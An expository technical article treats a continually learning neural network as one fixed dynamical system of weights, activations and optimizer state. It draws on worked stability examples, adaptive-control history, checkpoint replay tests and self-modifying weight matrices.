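# Analysing a model that keeps learning as one fixed system of weights and activations

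## The claim and its background

A neural network consists of simple units and the connections between them. The adjustable strengths of those connections are its *weights*. Its *activations* are the quantities it recomputes or carries forward as it processes input; in a language model they include the cached context. A *learning rule* computes the next weights from the present weights, the activations and the input. Engineers usually run the learning rule for a time, then switch it off and use the network with constant weights. Such a network is a *snapshot*. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes language-model systems of this kind, in which the model stays frozen and whatever persists between sessions is stored outside the weights.

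Other systems keep learning while they operate. An adaptive autopilot retunes its own gains in flight, and an animal's synapses change while it acts. These systems seem hard to analyse because the network someone examined yesterday has changed by today.

If a model keeps learning by a rule that never changes, its weights can count as part of its state, alongside its activations. The whole learner is then one recurrent system, meaning that its present state feeds into its next. The same function governs this system at every step, even as the weights change.

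### One small learner

A single unit that feeds back on itself through a single weight is enough to show the argument. Let $a$ be its activation, $w$ its weight and $x$ its input:

$$a_{t+1} = \tanh(w_t a_t + x_t)$$

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,w_t + \eta\, a_t^2$$

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The second line is a Hebbian learning rule, which strengthens a connection when the units at its two ends are active together. Here, the connection runs from a unit back to itself. The weight also decays at the rate $\lambda$, and $\eta$ sets the speed of learning.

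The argument has three steps. The rule is constant: $\lambda$, $\eta$ and the form of the second line are the same at step one and at step one million. The weight is a stored number, which both lines read and the second line overwrites, just as both lines read $a$ and the first overwrites it. So the pair $(a, w)$, together with the input, determines the next pair, and it does so through one unchanging map:

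$$(a_{t+1}, w_{t+1}) = F(a_t, w_t, x_t)$$

The pair is the learner's *joint state*, meaning everything one must know now to work out its future under given inputs. A system whose $F$ does not change is a *fixed system*. Realistic learners store more than this, such as the running averages of past gradients that many optimisers keep, and all of it belongs in the joint state.

The argument depends mostly on the first step. If someone changes $\eta$ by hand halfway through, $F$ changes and the argument fails, unless the description also includes whatever determined the change. "Fixed" applies only to $F$; the weight may move far from its initial value, and the learner's behaviour may change greatly with it.

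### Fixed points, eigenvalues and exponents

A *fixed point* is a state that the map sends to itself while the input stays constant. With no input, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.3$, the small learner has one at $a = 0$, $w = 0$, a second near $a = 0.625$, $w = 1.17$, and a third near $a = 0.995$, $w = 2.97$. The last two have mirror images with negative $a$. A fixed point is *stable* if the system returns to it after any small disturbance.

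The test for stability uses the *Jacobian*, the matrix of first derivatives, which describes how a small change in the state changes its next value. Along certain directions, this matrix only stretches or shrinks a disturbance, and its *eigenvalues* are the scaling factors. If an eigenvalue is complex, the disturbance also rotates, and the scaling factor is the eigenvalue's magnitude. Small disturbances die out if every eigenvalue has magnitude below 1, but a single eigenvalue with magnitude above 1 makes the point unstable. For systems written as differential equations, the corresponding test is whether every eigenvalue has a negative real part.

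The middle fixed point repays a closer look. Freeze the weight at 1.17, and the snapshot has only one derivative, $w(1-a^2)$, which is about 0.71. A disturbance to the activation loses 29% of its size at each step, so the snapshot is stable. Now hold the activation and let the weight move. Its disturbances shrink by a factor of 0.9, which is stable too. With both free to move, the Jacobian is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.71 & 0.38 \\ 0.38 & 0.90 \end{pmatrix}$$

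and its eigenvalues are about 1.20 and 0.42. The running learner is unstable at a point where each of its halves, taken alone, is stable. After a small push upwards, activation and weight climb together to the upper fixed point. After a small push downwards both decay to zero, and the learner loses whatever it had stored. Slower learning does not cure this. Cut $\lambda$ and $\eta$ a hundredfold and the fixed point stays where it was, still unstable, with disturbances that grow by about 0.4% per step where they had grown by 20%.

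Many systems never settle at a fixed point. Their stability can be measured with the *Lyapunov exponent*, the average exponential rate at which two nearby trajectories separate (positive) or converge (negative). At a fixed point, the largest exponent is the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue's magnitude, here about 0.18 per step. For a trajectory that doesn't settle, one multiplies the Jacobians from each step and takes the average exponential growth rate of the product. A positive exponent usually indicates chaos if the system's state stays within bounds.

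Large networks can show an effect similar to the one in the small learner. *Theory of coupled neuronal-synaptic dynamics* (2023) reports a phase called freezable chaos, in which changing synapses destabilise a fixed point that would be stable for the neurons alone. A learning rule can also depend on stability. Recurrent backpropagation, as the textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) derives it, lets the activations settle to a fixed point and then runs a second system of equations to find the errors. The matrices that govern the two systems have the same eigenvalues, so the second settles if the first does. If the activations do not reach a steady state, the algorithm does not converge.

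Fixed points of the joint state can also show where a learner keeps what it has learned. *The Evolution of Learning Algorithms for Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) examines a small network that learns Boolean functions of one variable, which map 0 or 1 to 0 or 1. Each of its fixed points has seven components: an input node, an output node, three hidden nodes and two learnable weights. A pair of fixed points of the whole system represents each function, and the two weights help to shape those fixed points. The network does not store the answer for input 0 in one weight and the answer for input 1 in the other, and the answers cannot be found in the weights alone.

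### Where the idea comes from

Control engineers were treating adjustable quantities as states long before anyone worried about continually trained models. A controller reads measurements from a machine, which engineers call the plant, and sets the plant's input. Its gains are the numbers by which it multiplies those measurements, and they correspond to weights. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, find the earliest engineering use of the biologists' word "adaptation" in a 1957 paper by Drenick and Shahbender, for whom an adaptive system monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. In 1958 Whitaker and colleagues put forward what became known as the MIT rule:

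$$\dot{\theta} = -k\, e\, \nabla_\theta e$$

Here $\theta$ is a control parameter, $e$ is the difference between the plant's output and a reference output, and $k$ is a constant. A fixed formula continually moves the parameter down the gradient of the squared error, much as training does with the weights of a neural network.

From the late 1950s onwards, engineers tried and failed to agree on what makes a controller adaptive. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe a "profusion of definitions", which differed over what adapted, in response to what, on what timescale and from whose viewpoint. In *Adaptive Feedback Control*, Åström (1987) concluded that after three decades the field still had no definition by which one could inspect a controller and decide whether it was adaptive. Engineers agreed only that feedback with a constant gain is not adaptive. Åström's pragmatic solution was to treat adaptive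 control as a special type of nonlinear feedback in which some states change quickly and others slowly, and engineers choose to view the slow states as parameters.

*Adaptive Control Theory*, an encyclopaedia article, shows that whether a controller counts as adaptive depends on which control policies are taken as basic. A relay controller applies the same force whatever the size of the error, so the ratio of its output to the error is large for small errors and small for large ones. To an engineer who thinks in terms of pure gains, the relay appears to adjust its gain to the error, and some had classed it as "passively adaptive". If the engineer counts relays among the basic policies, the same controller is no longer adaptive, although its hardware is unchanged. Even a simple servo is adaptive if the basic policies are fixed output voltages. The article concludes that every controller is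 in some sense adaptive, and does not present this as a defect. Designers extend their range by treating controllers they once considered adaptive as new basic policies.

Adjustable gains can make a difference even when the whole controller is a fixed system. *Adaptive Control* (Åström, 1987) gives the example of an integrator whose sign is unknown. The plant obeys $\dot{y} = bu$, where $b$ is either +1 or −1. Constant-gain feedback sets $u = -ky$, which gives $\dot{y} = -bky$. No constant $k$ stabilizes the plant for both signs, but a universal stabilizer, which is a fixed nonlinear feedback system, can stabilize it for either.

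Moving the parameters into the state makes the system harder to analyse, as *Adaptive Control* (Åström, 1989), a later conference paper, makes explicit. A linear plant and a linear controller with constant parameters form a linear closed loop, which is easy to analyse. Once the parameters become states, states multiply other states and the system is nonlinear. It is also larger. For a plant with two states and four unknown parameters, a simple gradient rule leads to a differential equation of order 10: two equations for the plant, four for the parameters and four to generate the signals that the rule uses. A least-squares rule adds ten more, which brings the system to order 20 for a plant of order 2.

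Neuroscientists arrived at equations of the same form. *A view of Neural Networks as dynamical systems* (2009) describes a model in which neurons run for many time steps, then a fixed formula shrinks each weight by a set factor and adds a term that depends on the neurons' average activity. The neurons and synapses together form one dynamical system with two timescales. This is almost the same as Åström's description, with synapses in place of gains.

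### Networks that learn with constant weights

So far the argument has only relabelled the learner's changing weights as states. From about 1990, Peter Conwell, Neil Cotter and Steven Younger worked on networks that learn even though their connection strengths actually stay constant.

In *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, Cotter and Conwell (1990) proved that recurrent networks with constant weights can approximate learning algorithms that change weights, for most of the networks and algorithms then in use. They concluded that a system may show learning behaviour without any change in its synapses. In *Learning algorithms and fixed dynamics* (1991), they described this as an equivalence between learning algorithms and nonlinear systems whose differential equations have fixed coefficients.

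The construction turns each changing weight into a signal that circulates in a loop. An ordinary network multiplies an activation by a weight. Once the weight is itself an activation, the network needs extra units to multiply the two signals. The constant weights encode the learning algorithm instead of a particular task, and the circulating signals hold what the network has learned. Younger and Redd (2010), in *Computing by Means of Physics-Based Optical Neural Networks*, point out that such a network must be recurrent even if the original was not, that it is usually larger, and that the theorem proves suitable weights exist without giving a way to find them. They broke backpropagation (the standard method of computing how each weight should change to reduce the error) into small sub-tasks, trained or designed a small network for each, and joined the pieces by hand. They describe the joining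 as slow and prone to errors.

They then ran the resulting networks on a test bench that performed the multiplications with light and the remaining operations in software. One network, PlanTran, learns any function that a single sigmoid unit with one adjustable weight between −4 and +4 can compute. It learned in 13 steps on average, about as fast as ordinary backpropagation. It needed 29 neurons and 100 constant synapses to replace that one adjustable weight. A second network, BooLean, learns any of the 14 linearly separable functions of two Boolean arguments, such as AND or NOR. It has only 33 neurons and 56 synapses because its pulse code lets it multiply with few resources. Its runs with the shorter pulse trains converged in 15 to 21 steps. The results show that the construction works on real hardware, but tiny problems like these show little about how it would scale.

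Younger, Conwell and Cotter (1999), in *Fixed-weight on-line learning*, built four such networks, two of them with standard backpropagation embedded in the weights, and perturbed the weights. The networks mostly tolerated this, but the recurrent connections that store information had to be accurate to within 0.5%. This is probably because a loop that holds a value must multiply it by almost exactly 1 on every pass, and a factor of 1 is the boundary between stable and unstable behaviour. At a factor of 0.995, with no correction from outside, a stored value falls to about 61% of its size in a hundred steps.

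Nobody has to wire in the learning algorithm by hand. In *Dynamical learning of dynamics* (2019), the networks' weights are adjusted during pretraining and then permanently fixed. The networks then learn to generate new dynamics by imitating a teacher, and they keep generating them after the teacher's signal stops.

People disagree about whether anything like this could work at the scale of a modern model. Steven Byrnes, who wrote *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, grants in the discussion under it that a recurrent network with a billion-dimensional state could in principle imitate the billion weights of another learner. But he does not believe that training would ever find such a network, or that it could run without many orders of magnitude of overhead. One commenter replies that, in their effect on the next token, updating the weights and updating the cached context are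 not so different in principle. Both may be right, since Byrnes is discussing feasibility and the commenter is discussing what counts as state. The relabelling argument depends only on the commenter's point and requires no extra neurons.

### Two views of what the claim is worth

Supporters of the joint description say it corrects neuroscientists' tendency to treat synapses as a fixed structure that shapes the activity of neurons. *Theory of coupled neuronal-synaptic dynamics* argues that synapses are also dynamic variables, because they change in response to that activity, and so it treats neurons and synapses "on equal footing". When a single state includes both and a single map updates it, researchers can apply the tools of dynamical systems theory to the learner as it runs, without assuming that learning has stopped.

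Sceptics reply that the description fits every learner with a constant rule, good or bad, and even a thermostat, so it cannot distinguish between them. The engineers' dispute over the word "adaptive" gives this objection some support, because that word could also apply to everything, so calling a particular machine adaptive gave no information about it.

The small learner suggests that the answer lies in what the joint description lets us calculate. Knowing that the learner was a fixed system was not enough to reveal the danger at its middle fixed point. We found that danger from the Jacobian, which we could write down only after putting the activation and the weight into one state. But that calculation involved two numbers, and a large model has billions, so we still need to ask which analyses the joint description makes possible at that scale.

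## Writing down the complete state

The small learner's two equations generalise to a network of any size. Write $h$ for the activations that a learner carries forward, $w$ for its weights and $u$ for its input, and let a prime mark the value at the next step. With $f$ for the network's own computation and $g$ for the learning rule,

$$h' = f(h, w, u), \qquad w' = g(h, w, u)$$

In terms of the joint state $s = (h, w)$, this is

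$$s' = F(s, u), \qquad F(s,u) = \big(f(h,w,u),\; g(h,w,u)\big)$$

$F$ is fixed because $f$ and $g$ are. The weights and activations need not update at the same time. Many learning rules use the new activations, so that $w' = g(h', w, u)$. But $h'$ is a function of $h$, $w$ and $u$, so substituting it gives $w'$ as a function of the current state and input.

The analyst chooses what counts as a step. When a language model trains on batches of text, a convenient step is one update of the weights. The model computes activations for the batch, uses them to find the gradient and then discards them, so $h$ is empty between steps. A model that updates its weights in the middle of a conversation still holds its cached context afterwards, so its complete state includes $h$ as well as $w$.

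### Learners as Moore machines

Computer scientists call a system of this form a *Moore machine*. It has a set of states, a readout function that gives the output for each state, and an update function that takes a state and an input to the next state. Here $F$ is the update function. The readout is less obvious, because a Moore machine's output depends only on its state, whereas a network's answer also depends on the question.

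Spivak (2021), in *Learners' Languages*, gets round this by letting the readout be a whole function. He starts from a definition that he had published with Brendan Fong and Rémy Tuyéras. A learner that turns elements of a set $A$ into elements of a set $B$ has a set $P$ of possible parameter values and three functions:

$$I: A\times P \to B, \qquad U: A\times B\times P\to P, \qquad R: A\times B\times P\to A$$

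$I$ ("implement") gives the network's answer to an input. $U$ ("update") gives the new parameters after a training pair, which is an input together with the desired output. $R$ ("request") gives a corrected input, which is used to train the preceding part of the network. Spivak proves that such a learner is the same thing as a generalised Moore machine whose states are the elements of $P$ and whose input is a training pair. The machine's readout is the pair of functions obtained by fixing the parameters in $I$ and $R$ at their current values, and the first of these functions is the snapshot. Shapiro and Spivak (2022), in *Dynamic Operads, Dynamic Categories*, call a learner *static* if every update returns the state it started from, as happens when learning is switched off.

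For an analyst, the most useful addition is an exact criterion for when a smaller description is enough. A map between learners is a function from $P$ to another parameter set $P'$ that leaves the answers and requests unchanged and gives the same result whether it is applied before or after an update. If a program keeps a log of past errors that nothing ever reads, dropping the log is such a map, so the description can leave it out.

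The theory also covers systems in which one learner feeds another. The state set of the combined system is the product $P \times Q$, so its number of variables is the sum of theirs. Spivak notes that without $R$ there is no consistent way to define the combined update. The theory also gives a precise meaning to the claim that a learning rule never changes. In Spivak's logic, a proposition about a learner is a condition that, if it holds now, still holds after any possible input. One of his examples is "this learner follows gradient descent". But the general theory treats the states as a set with no distance between them, so analysing stability requires going back to the numerical $F$ and its derivatives.

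### What the weights leave out

A learner with a single weight is enough to show how the weights alone can mislead. Suppose its error is $w^2/2$, so that the gradient is $w$, and suppose it learns by *momentum*, which moves the weight along a decaying total $m$ of past gradients:

$$m' = 0.9\,m + w, \qquad w' = w - 0.1\,m'$$

Someone saves only the weight, when it equals 1. If $m$ was 5, the next weight is 0.45. If $m$ was −5, the next weight is 1.35. The saved file and the gradient are the same in both cases, but the weight moves in opposite directions. Discarding $m$ preserves the readout but not the update, so it fails Spivak's criterion.

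Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, keeps two averages for every weight. With $G$ for the gradient and $n$ for the number of the update, and leaving out weight decay, its rule is

$$m' = \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)G, \qquad v' = \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)G^2$$

$$w' = w - \alpha_n\,\frac{m'/(1-\beta_1^{\,n})}{\sqrt{v'/(1-\beta_2^{\,n})}+\epsilon}$$

The averages $m$ and $v$ belong in the state, and so does the counter $n$. The update uses $n$ to correct the averages for having started at zero and to set the learning rate $\alpha_n$, which engineers normally vary over a run. Mathematical formalisations of training also include this kind of extra state. *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning* (2024) defines a stateful update by adding a separate state object beside the parameters, and *Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning* (2021) treats momentum and Adam in this way.

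The rest of the inventory depends on the training program. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of one such program, which trained a language model with 1.61 billion parameters so that outsiders could repeat any step of the run and get exactly the same bits. The learning rate depends on how many tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) the run has consumed, and the batch size jumps at 4 billion and 360 billion tokens, so the state has to include a token count. To resume the data stream, the training program saves how many documents the run has taken from each source, how many passes it has made through each, the exact state of the random generator that picks the next source, and the leftover text in the buffer that packs documents into training windows.

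If the state includes the position in the data and the corpus is fixed, such a run has no external inputs, and $s' = F(s)$. An analyst may instead treat the data as external input, and then whatever supplies the data keeps track of the position, outside the state. Either choice works if the analyst uses it consistently.

An ordinary random number generator has an internal state that changes with every draw, so that state must be saved too. For most purposes, Donaghy and colleagues use a counter-based generator, which computes the $i$-th random number directly from the seed and $i$. The seed is then a constant of $F$, and only the position $i$ needs to be saved.

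Some learners also keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past examples that they reuse for further training. Two learners that start with the same weights but different buffers will soon have different weights. A buffer can hold a million examples of 4,096 tokens each, which is about 4 billion numbers.

The easiest variables to leave out of the state are those that rarely affect what happens next. The OPEN-1B program skips five weight updates whenever the size of the gradient exceeds 5, which happened twice in 80,957 steps. For a few steps after each event, the next updates depended on how many skips remained. At any other time, nobody would have noticed that this number was missing.

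### The closure test

Any such list may be incomplete, so we need to check it. We can save the state at some step, let the learner continue, and record its inputs. We then load the saved state in a fresh process, feed in the recorded inputs, and compare the two runs. If the saved state is complete, it determines every later state under those inputs, so the runs must agree. If they disagree, either the saved state leaves out something that affects later states, or the two runs did not use the same $F$.

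Agreement between the replay and the original run is weaker evidence than disagreement, because a missing variable may have had the same value both times. Changing everything that should make no difference, such as the process, the machine and the time of day, helps expose such variables. The replay should also be long enough to cross scheduled events. In OPEN-1B, a replay that stays between 4 and 360 billion tokens would not expose a missing batch-size setting.

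Engineering problems broke the OPEN-1B run into seven segments, and each restart served as a closure test. The new segment started from an earlier checkpoint and repeated some of the old segment's steps. Donaghy and colleagues then compared the two segments' *hashes*, short fingerprints of the state, for the repeated steps. Hashing took about 6 seconds of a typical 28-second step.

An analyst can also save the state without listing every variable. *CRIUgpu* (2025) describes a tool that pauses a program running on GPUs (the processors that do most training) and copies it so that it can resume later. This is a good way to get a complete state, but the resulting memory image doesn't identify which variables matter.

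### When equal states give different bits

Even a complete state can fail the test, because computers round numbers. In arithmetic with three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,010. A GPU splits long sums into many partial sums, so any change in how it splits them can change the last bits of the result.

In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trace such changes to the number of GPUs, to tuning software that chooses among routines partly by timing them, and to operations that add numbers in whatever order the threads finish. When they ran Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model with about 8 billion weights, on four GPUs instead of two, 18 times as many of its next-token predictions changed in a 4-bit number format as in a 16-bit one. Repeating the two-GPU run gave the same bits every time.

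So the state in that comparison was complete, but the two-GPU and four-GPU setups compute slightly different versions of $F$. If thread timing affects the result, the machine computes no single $F$ at the level of bits unless the timing counts as an input. Server load is another hidden input in deployed models. A post by Thinking Machines Lab, which Willison (2025) quotes, attributes most of the variation in language-model services to this load, which sets how many requests the server processes together and so changes the order of the sums. If a learner updates its weights while serving users, other people's traffic would then be part of $u$.

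These differences are in the last digit, but a learner can amplify them. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing one bit of the initial parameters leads to a vastly different final model.

Engineers can remove the problem, but doing so slows training. Donaghy and colleagues fix the order of every sum and get identical bits from NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors, but their training runs 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than a standard implementation. Rhyner and colleagues rely on the fact that order doesn't matter when no rounding occurs. Their method uses a little extra computation to check whether a 4-bit matrix product is exact, and recomputes it exactly if the check can't confirm that. In 200-step experiments, the training states matched bit for bit between AMD and NVIDIA hardware. In timing tests on AMD hardware, the method made a training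 step take between 11.8% and 77.3% longer. Large developers have begun to accept this sort of slowdown too. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4's training system as deterministic from end to end.

When exactness is impractical, an analyst can still run a weaker closure test. The analyst first restores the fullest available state several times, runs the copies forward, and measures how far they drift apart, which gives the drift due to rounding alone. The analyst then restores the shorter state that the analysis will use. If runs from it differ from the original by clearly more than the rounding drift, the shorter state is missing a variable. The test won't detect an omission whose effect is smaller than that drift.

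### Counting the state of an 8-billion-weight model

Adam's averages add 16 billion numbers to the state of an open-weight model with 8 billion weights. The cached context comes on top. For every token it has read, each layer of the model stores a *key* and a *value*, two vectors that the model consults when it processes later tokens. The size of this cache follows from the model's published shape. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models on which Rhyner and colleagues timed their method, has 32 layers, with 8 key/value heads in each and 128 numbers per head. One token therefore adds

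$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 = 65{,}536$$

numbers to the state.

| Part of the state | Size (numbers) |
|---|---|
| Weights | 8 billion |
| Adam's averages of the gradient | 8 billion |
| Adam's averages of the squared gradient | 8 billion |
| Cached context of 8,192 tokens | 0.54 billion |
| Cached context of 131,072 tokens (the model's maximum) | 8.6 billion |

The state totals about 24.5 billion numbers with a short conversation in progress and about 32.6 billion with a full context. With a full context, the cache holds more numbers than the model has weights, and saving only the weights would keep about a quarter of the state. The counters and generator states add almost nothing to the total, but the closure test still fails without them.

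The number of values in the state also depends on when it is saved. Many training programs add up gradients over several small batches before they change the weights, and OPEN-1B uses between 4 and 12 small batches per update. Partway through that sum, the state includes the partial gradient, which adds one number for each weight, so it is simpler to save between updates. Some programs keep a high-precision master copy of the weights and compute with a rounded copy. The master copy is then part of the state, and the rounded copy can be left out because it can be computed from the master copy.

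Architecture can shrink the state. In most layers of OPEN-1B, a token can attend only to the last 512 tokens. Older keys and values can't affect anything those layers will compute, so they drop out of the state. The state is still far too large for anyone to write out its Jacobian, which has as many entries as the square of the state's dimension.

### Where the map stops being constant

$F$ stays constant only as long as nobody edits it, and Donaghy and colleagues had to edit theirs during development. Their model rounds its weights to 8-bit values, and in an earlier run the width of the rounding steps was a trained parameter. After about 2,000 updates, the gradient in the first block of the network grew past 1,000. The widths had drifted until rounding error swamped the weights, and the noisy gradients then made the drift worse. The engineers stopped training the widths and recomputed them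 from the current weights at every step. This removed a set of variables from the state and changed the learning rule, so an analysis of the old $F$ would have described a runaway that the new $F$ does not have.

Changes that engineers specify in advance can be part of the fixed map $F$. OPEN-1B's batch-size jumps and skipped updates, for example, are branches inside $F$, and variables in the state determine which branch applies. When someone decides on a change after looking at a loss curve, the practical course is to analyse the old and new maps separately, starting the new one from the old one's final state.

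The state can also grow. It gains components when a replay buffer gains an entry, when a network gains a layer, and whenever a token is added to the cached context. A fixed $F$ can still exist if it is defined on states of every size and a constant rule decides when to grow. But at a step where the state grows, the Jacobian is not square, so it has no eigenvalues. If the state has a maximum size, one can reserve all the slots from the start and mark the unused ones as empty. *Poly* (Spivak, 2020) offers a more general language, in which the inputs a system can accept and its connections to other systems may depend on its current state.

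A learner's outputs often affect its later inputs. A user replies to what the model wrote, or a robot's movement changes what its camera sees. This doesn't change $F$, which only gives the next state for whatever input arrives, and a replay with recorded inputs will still pass the closure test. But the recorded inputs can't be used to predict what would have happened had the learner been in a slightly different state, because it would have acted differently and received different inputs. Including the environment in the state solves this problem. *Learners' Languages* gives the standard case from control engineering, in which a controller and a plant each receive the other's output as input. The combined machine has a state for each pair of controller state and plant state, and its only remaining input comes from outside. This works when the environment is a simulator, but not when it is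 a population of users, because nobody can write down an update function for them.

Reinforcement learning on language models deliberately creates such a loop by training the model on text it has generated. Usually one program generates the text and another computes how probable each token was. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* points out that, because of rounding differences between the two programs, the learner no longer optimises the objective its designers wrote down. An analyst who assumes that one program does both jobs will therefore get $F$ wrong.

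The hardest case for the claim would seem to be a learner that rewrites its own learning rule. In 1993 Schmidhuber, in *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix*, designed a recurrent network that can read and change all of its own weights. Every connection has an address. Some output units hold the address of a weight to read, and its value then appears at a special input unit. Others hold the address of a weight to change, and one more output unit, $\triangle$, sets the size of the change:

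$$w_{ij}(t+1) = w_{ij}(t) + \triangle(t)\; g\big(\lVert \mathrm{adr}(w_{ij}) - \mathrm{mod}(t)\rVert^2\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{mod}(t)$ is the address the network has selected, and $g$ (not the learning rule above) is a function close to 1 when the two addresses match and close to 0 otherwise. The weights that compute $\mathrm{mod}$ and $\triangle$ also have addresses, so the network can change how it changes itself. Schmidhuber presented this as a thought experiment, without testing it.

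Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, built a version that runs at a practical speed. A matrix $W$ receives an input $x$ and produces its ordinary output $y$ along with three signals that direct its own change, a key $k$, a query $q$ and a learning rate $\beta$:

$$y, k, q, \beta = W\phi(x), \qquad W' = W + \sigma(\beta)\,\big(W\phi(q) - W\phi(k)\big)\otimes\phi(k)$$

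The functions $\phi$ and $\sigma$ only rescale their arguments, and $\otimes$ multiplies two vectors into a matrix. In effect, the update moves what the matrix returns for $k$ part of the way towards what it returns for $q$. In a test on six video games, agents with this mechanism scored 20.0 on unseen levels, against 15.3 for the same design without self-modification. When Irie and colleagues wiped the accumulated weight changes at regular intervals, discarding that part of the state, the score fell to 16.1 and most of the benefit was lost.

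$F$ is constant in both designs because the formula that applies the weight changes is constant. An engineer could still fairly say that the learning rule changes, since the weights determine how they will change. In the 2022 design, the formula contains no trained numbers, and gradient descent sets only the initial matrix. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023), a later application of the design, describes this matrix as encoding the seed of the self-modification algorithm. Two such layers of the same size can share one $F$ and still learn in completely different ways, because their initial matrices differ. Irie and colleagues add that nothing guarantees that the changes will keep serving the objective the layer was trained for.

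A model that keeps learning can be treated as a fixed system whenever some top-level rule $F$ stays constant, and if a rule changes, an analyst can always look for a constant one at a higher level. If a model could edit its own training script, the script's text would become part of the state, and $F$ would be the interpreter that runs it. That $F$ is constant, but it is the same for every possible script, so an analyst can learn almost nothing from it about this particular model.

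## Checking that the running learner is stable

Once the map $F$ has numbers in it, an analyst can test it for stability. Testing only snapshots, by stopping learning at several points in the run and checking that the activations settle each time, can give the wrong answer. This happens at one fixed point of the single-weight learner in the first section. In the next example it happens at every value of the weight, although the learning rule looks sensible.

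### Stable snapshots, unstable learner

$$h' = 0.9h + w, \qquad w' = w + r(d-h)$$

The activation $h$ keeps nine-tenths of its value at each step and adds the weight $w$. The learning rule raises the weight when $h$ is below a target $d$ and lowers it when $h$ is above $d$. The constant $r$ sets the speed of learning. The only fixed point is the desired one, with $h=d$ and $w=d/10$.

If we freeze the weight, a disturbance to $h$ shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step whatever value the weight has. Every snapshot is therefore stable. With learning on, the Jacobian and the equation for its eigenvalues are

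$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 1\\ -r & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda^2 - 1.9\lambda + 0.9 + r = 0$$

When $r$ exceeds 0.0025, the eigenvalues are a complex pair of magnitude $\sqrt{0.9+r}$, so the learner is stable only for $r$ between 0 and 0.1. At $r=0.05$ the magnitude is about 0.975 and disturbances die out. At $r=0.2$ it is about 1.049, and the learner swings around its target with a period of about 14 steps, each swing about twice as large as the last.

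The cause is the delay between a change in the weight and the activation's response. Ten steps after the change, the activation has covered only about 65% of the distance to its new level. The rule keeps raising the weight while $h$ is below $d$, so the weight is far too high by the time $h$ reaches $d$. Then $h$ overshoots, and the same thing happens in reverse.

Engineers met this problem early. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that the MIT rule turned out to cause instability, especially when the adjustment of the parameters lagged well behind the measurement of the error. Mareels (1986), in *Dynamics of Adaptive Control*, gives a case with an exact limit. The controller multiplies a constant input $R$ by an adjustable gain and passes the result to a plant with the transfer function $k_p/(s+1)^2$, which means an amplification of $k_p$ followed by two equal lags. The gain acts on the input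 and forms no loop around the plant, so every snapshot is stable. But if the MIT rule adjusts the gain at speed $g$, the running system is unstable whenever

$$gR^2 > \frac{2}{k_p}$$

This holds even if the designer's model of the plant is exact. The input is squared, so doubling it has the same effect as learning four times as fast. With $g=k_p=1$, the system is stable at $R=1$ and unstable at $R=2$. An analyst who has tested a learner at one input level can't assume the result holds at a higher one.

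### Averaging

If learning is slow enough, there is a shortcut that avoids the joint Jacobian. In the example above, $h$ settles at $10w$ when the weight is held constant. We can put this value into the learning rule and get an equation for the weight alone:

$$w' = w + r(d - 10w)$$

Its eigenvalue is $1-10r$. This is the simplest case of *averaging*. If a varying input keeps the activations moving, one holds the weights constant, averages the weight update over the resulting activity, and studies the averaged equation. The method depends on timescale separation, meaning that the weights change so slowly that the activations settle before the weights move noticeably. Åström's definition of adaptive control is based on the same division into fast and slow states.

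| Learning speed $r$ | Magnitude of the largest eigenvalue | Slow eigenvalue predicted by averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9887 | 0.990 |
| 0.01 | 0.954 | 0.900 |
| 0.05 | 0.975 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 1.025 | −0.500 |
| 0.2 | 1.049 | −1.000 |

At $r=0.001$ the prediction from averaging is very good. At $r=0.1$ averaging predicts that a disturbance vanishes in a single step, when in fact the learner is on the edge of instability. Averaging puts the limit of stability at $r=0.2$, twice the true value.

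Within its range, averaging can detect instability as well as stability. It explains why slower learning did not stabilise the single-weight learner of the first section. Once the activation has settled, the equation for the weight alone gives the same slow growth as the full Jacobian. Slow learning removes instability caused by delay, but not instability in the averaged equation itself.

Mareels gives the conditions for using averaging to analyse an adaptive controller. Adaptation must be slow, and the system must be stable at every moment if the weights are frozen at their current values, because otherwise the activations have no steady behaviour to settle into. The system must also stay near its intended behaviour, since large errors cause large updates and the weights then no longer change slowly. The conclusions are therefore local and give little information about a learner that starts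 far from its target.

How slow learning must be also depends on the snapshot. If $h$ keeps a fraction $\rho$ of its value instead of 0.9, the joint system is stable for $r$ between 0 and $1-\rho$. The learning speed can therefore be at most 0.01 when $\rho=0.99$, and at most 0.001 when $\rho=0.999$. So a learner whose weights drift towards the edge of snapshot stability can lose its timescale separation even if the learning rate stays the same.

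### Lyapunov functions

Eigenvalues describe small disturbances, and averaging needs slow learning. A *Lyapunov function* can do without either restriction. It is a quantity calculated from the state that is zero at the desired state, positive elsewhere, and never increases while the system runs. If such a function also grows without limit as the state does, the state can never escape to infinity. (Lyapunov exponents are a separate tool, named after the same mathematician.)

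Suppose that a quantity $x$ grows by itself at an unknown positive rate $a$, and that a controller opposes the growth with a gain $k$, which it raises for as long as $x$ differs from zero:

$$\dot{x} = (a-k)x, \qquad \dot{k} = cx^2$$

The obvious candidate is $x^2$, the squared error. It fails, because $x$ really does grow as long as $k$ is below $a$. We need to include the error in the gain:

$$V = cx^2 + (k-a)^2$$

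$$\dot{V} = 2cx^2(a-k) + 2(k-a)cx^2 = 0$$

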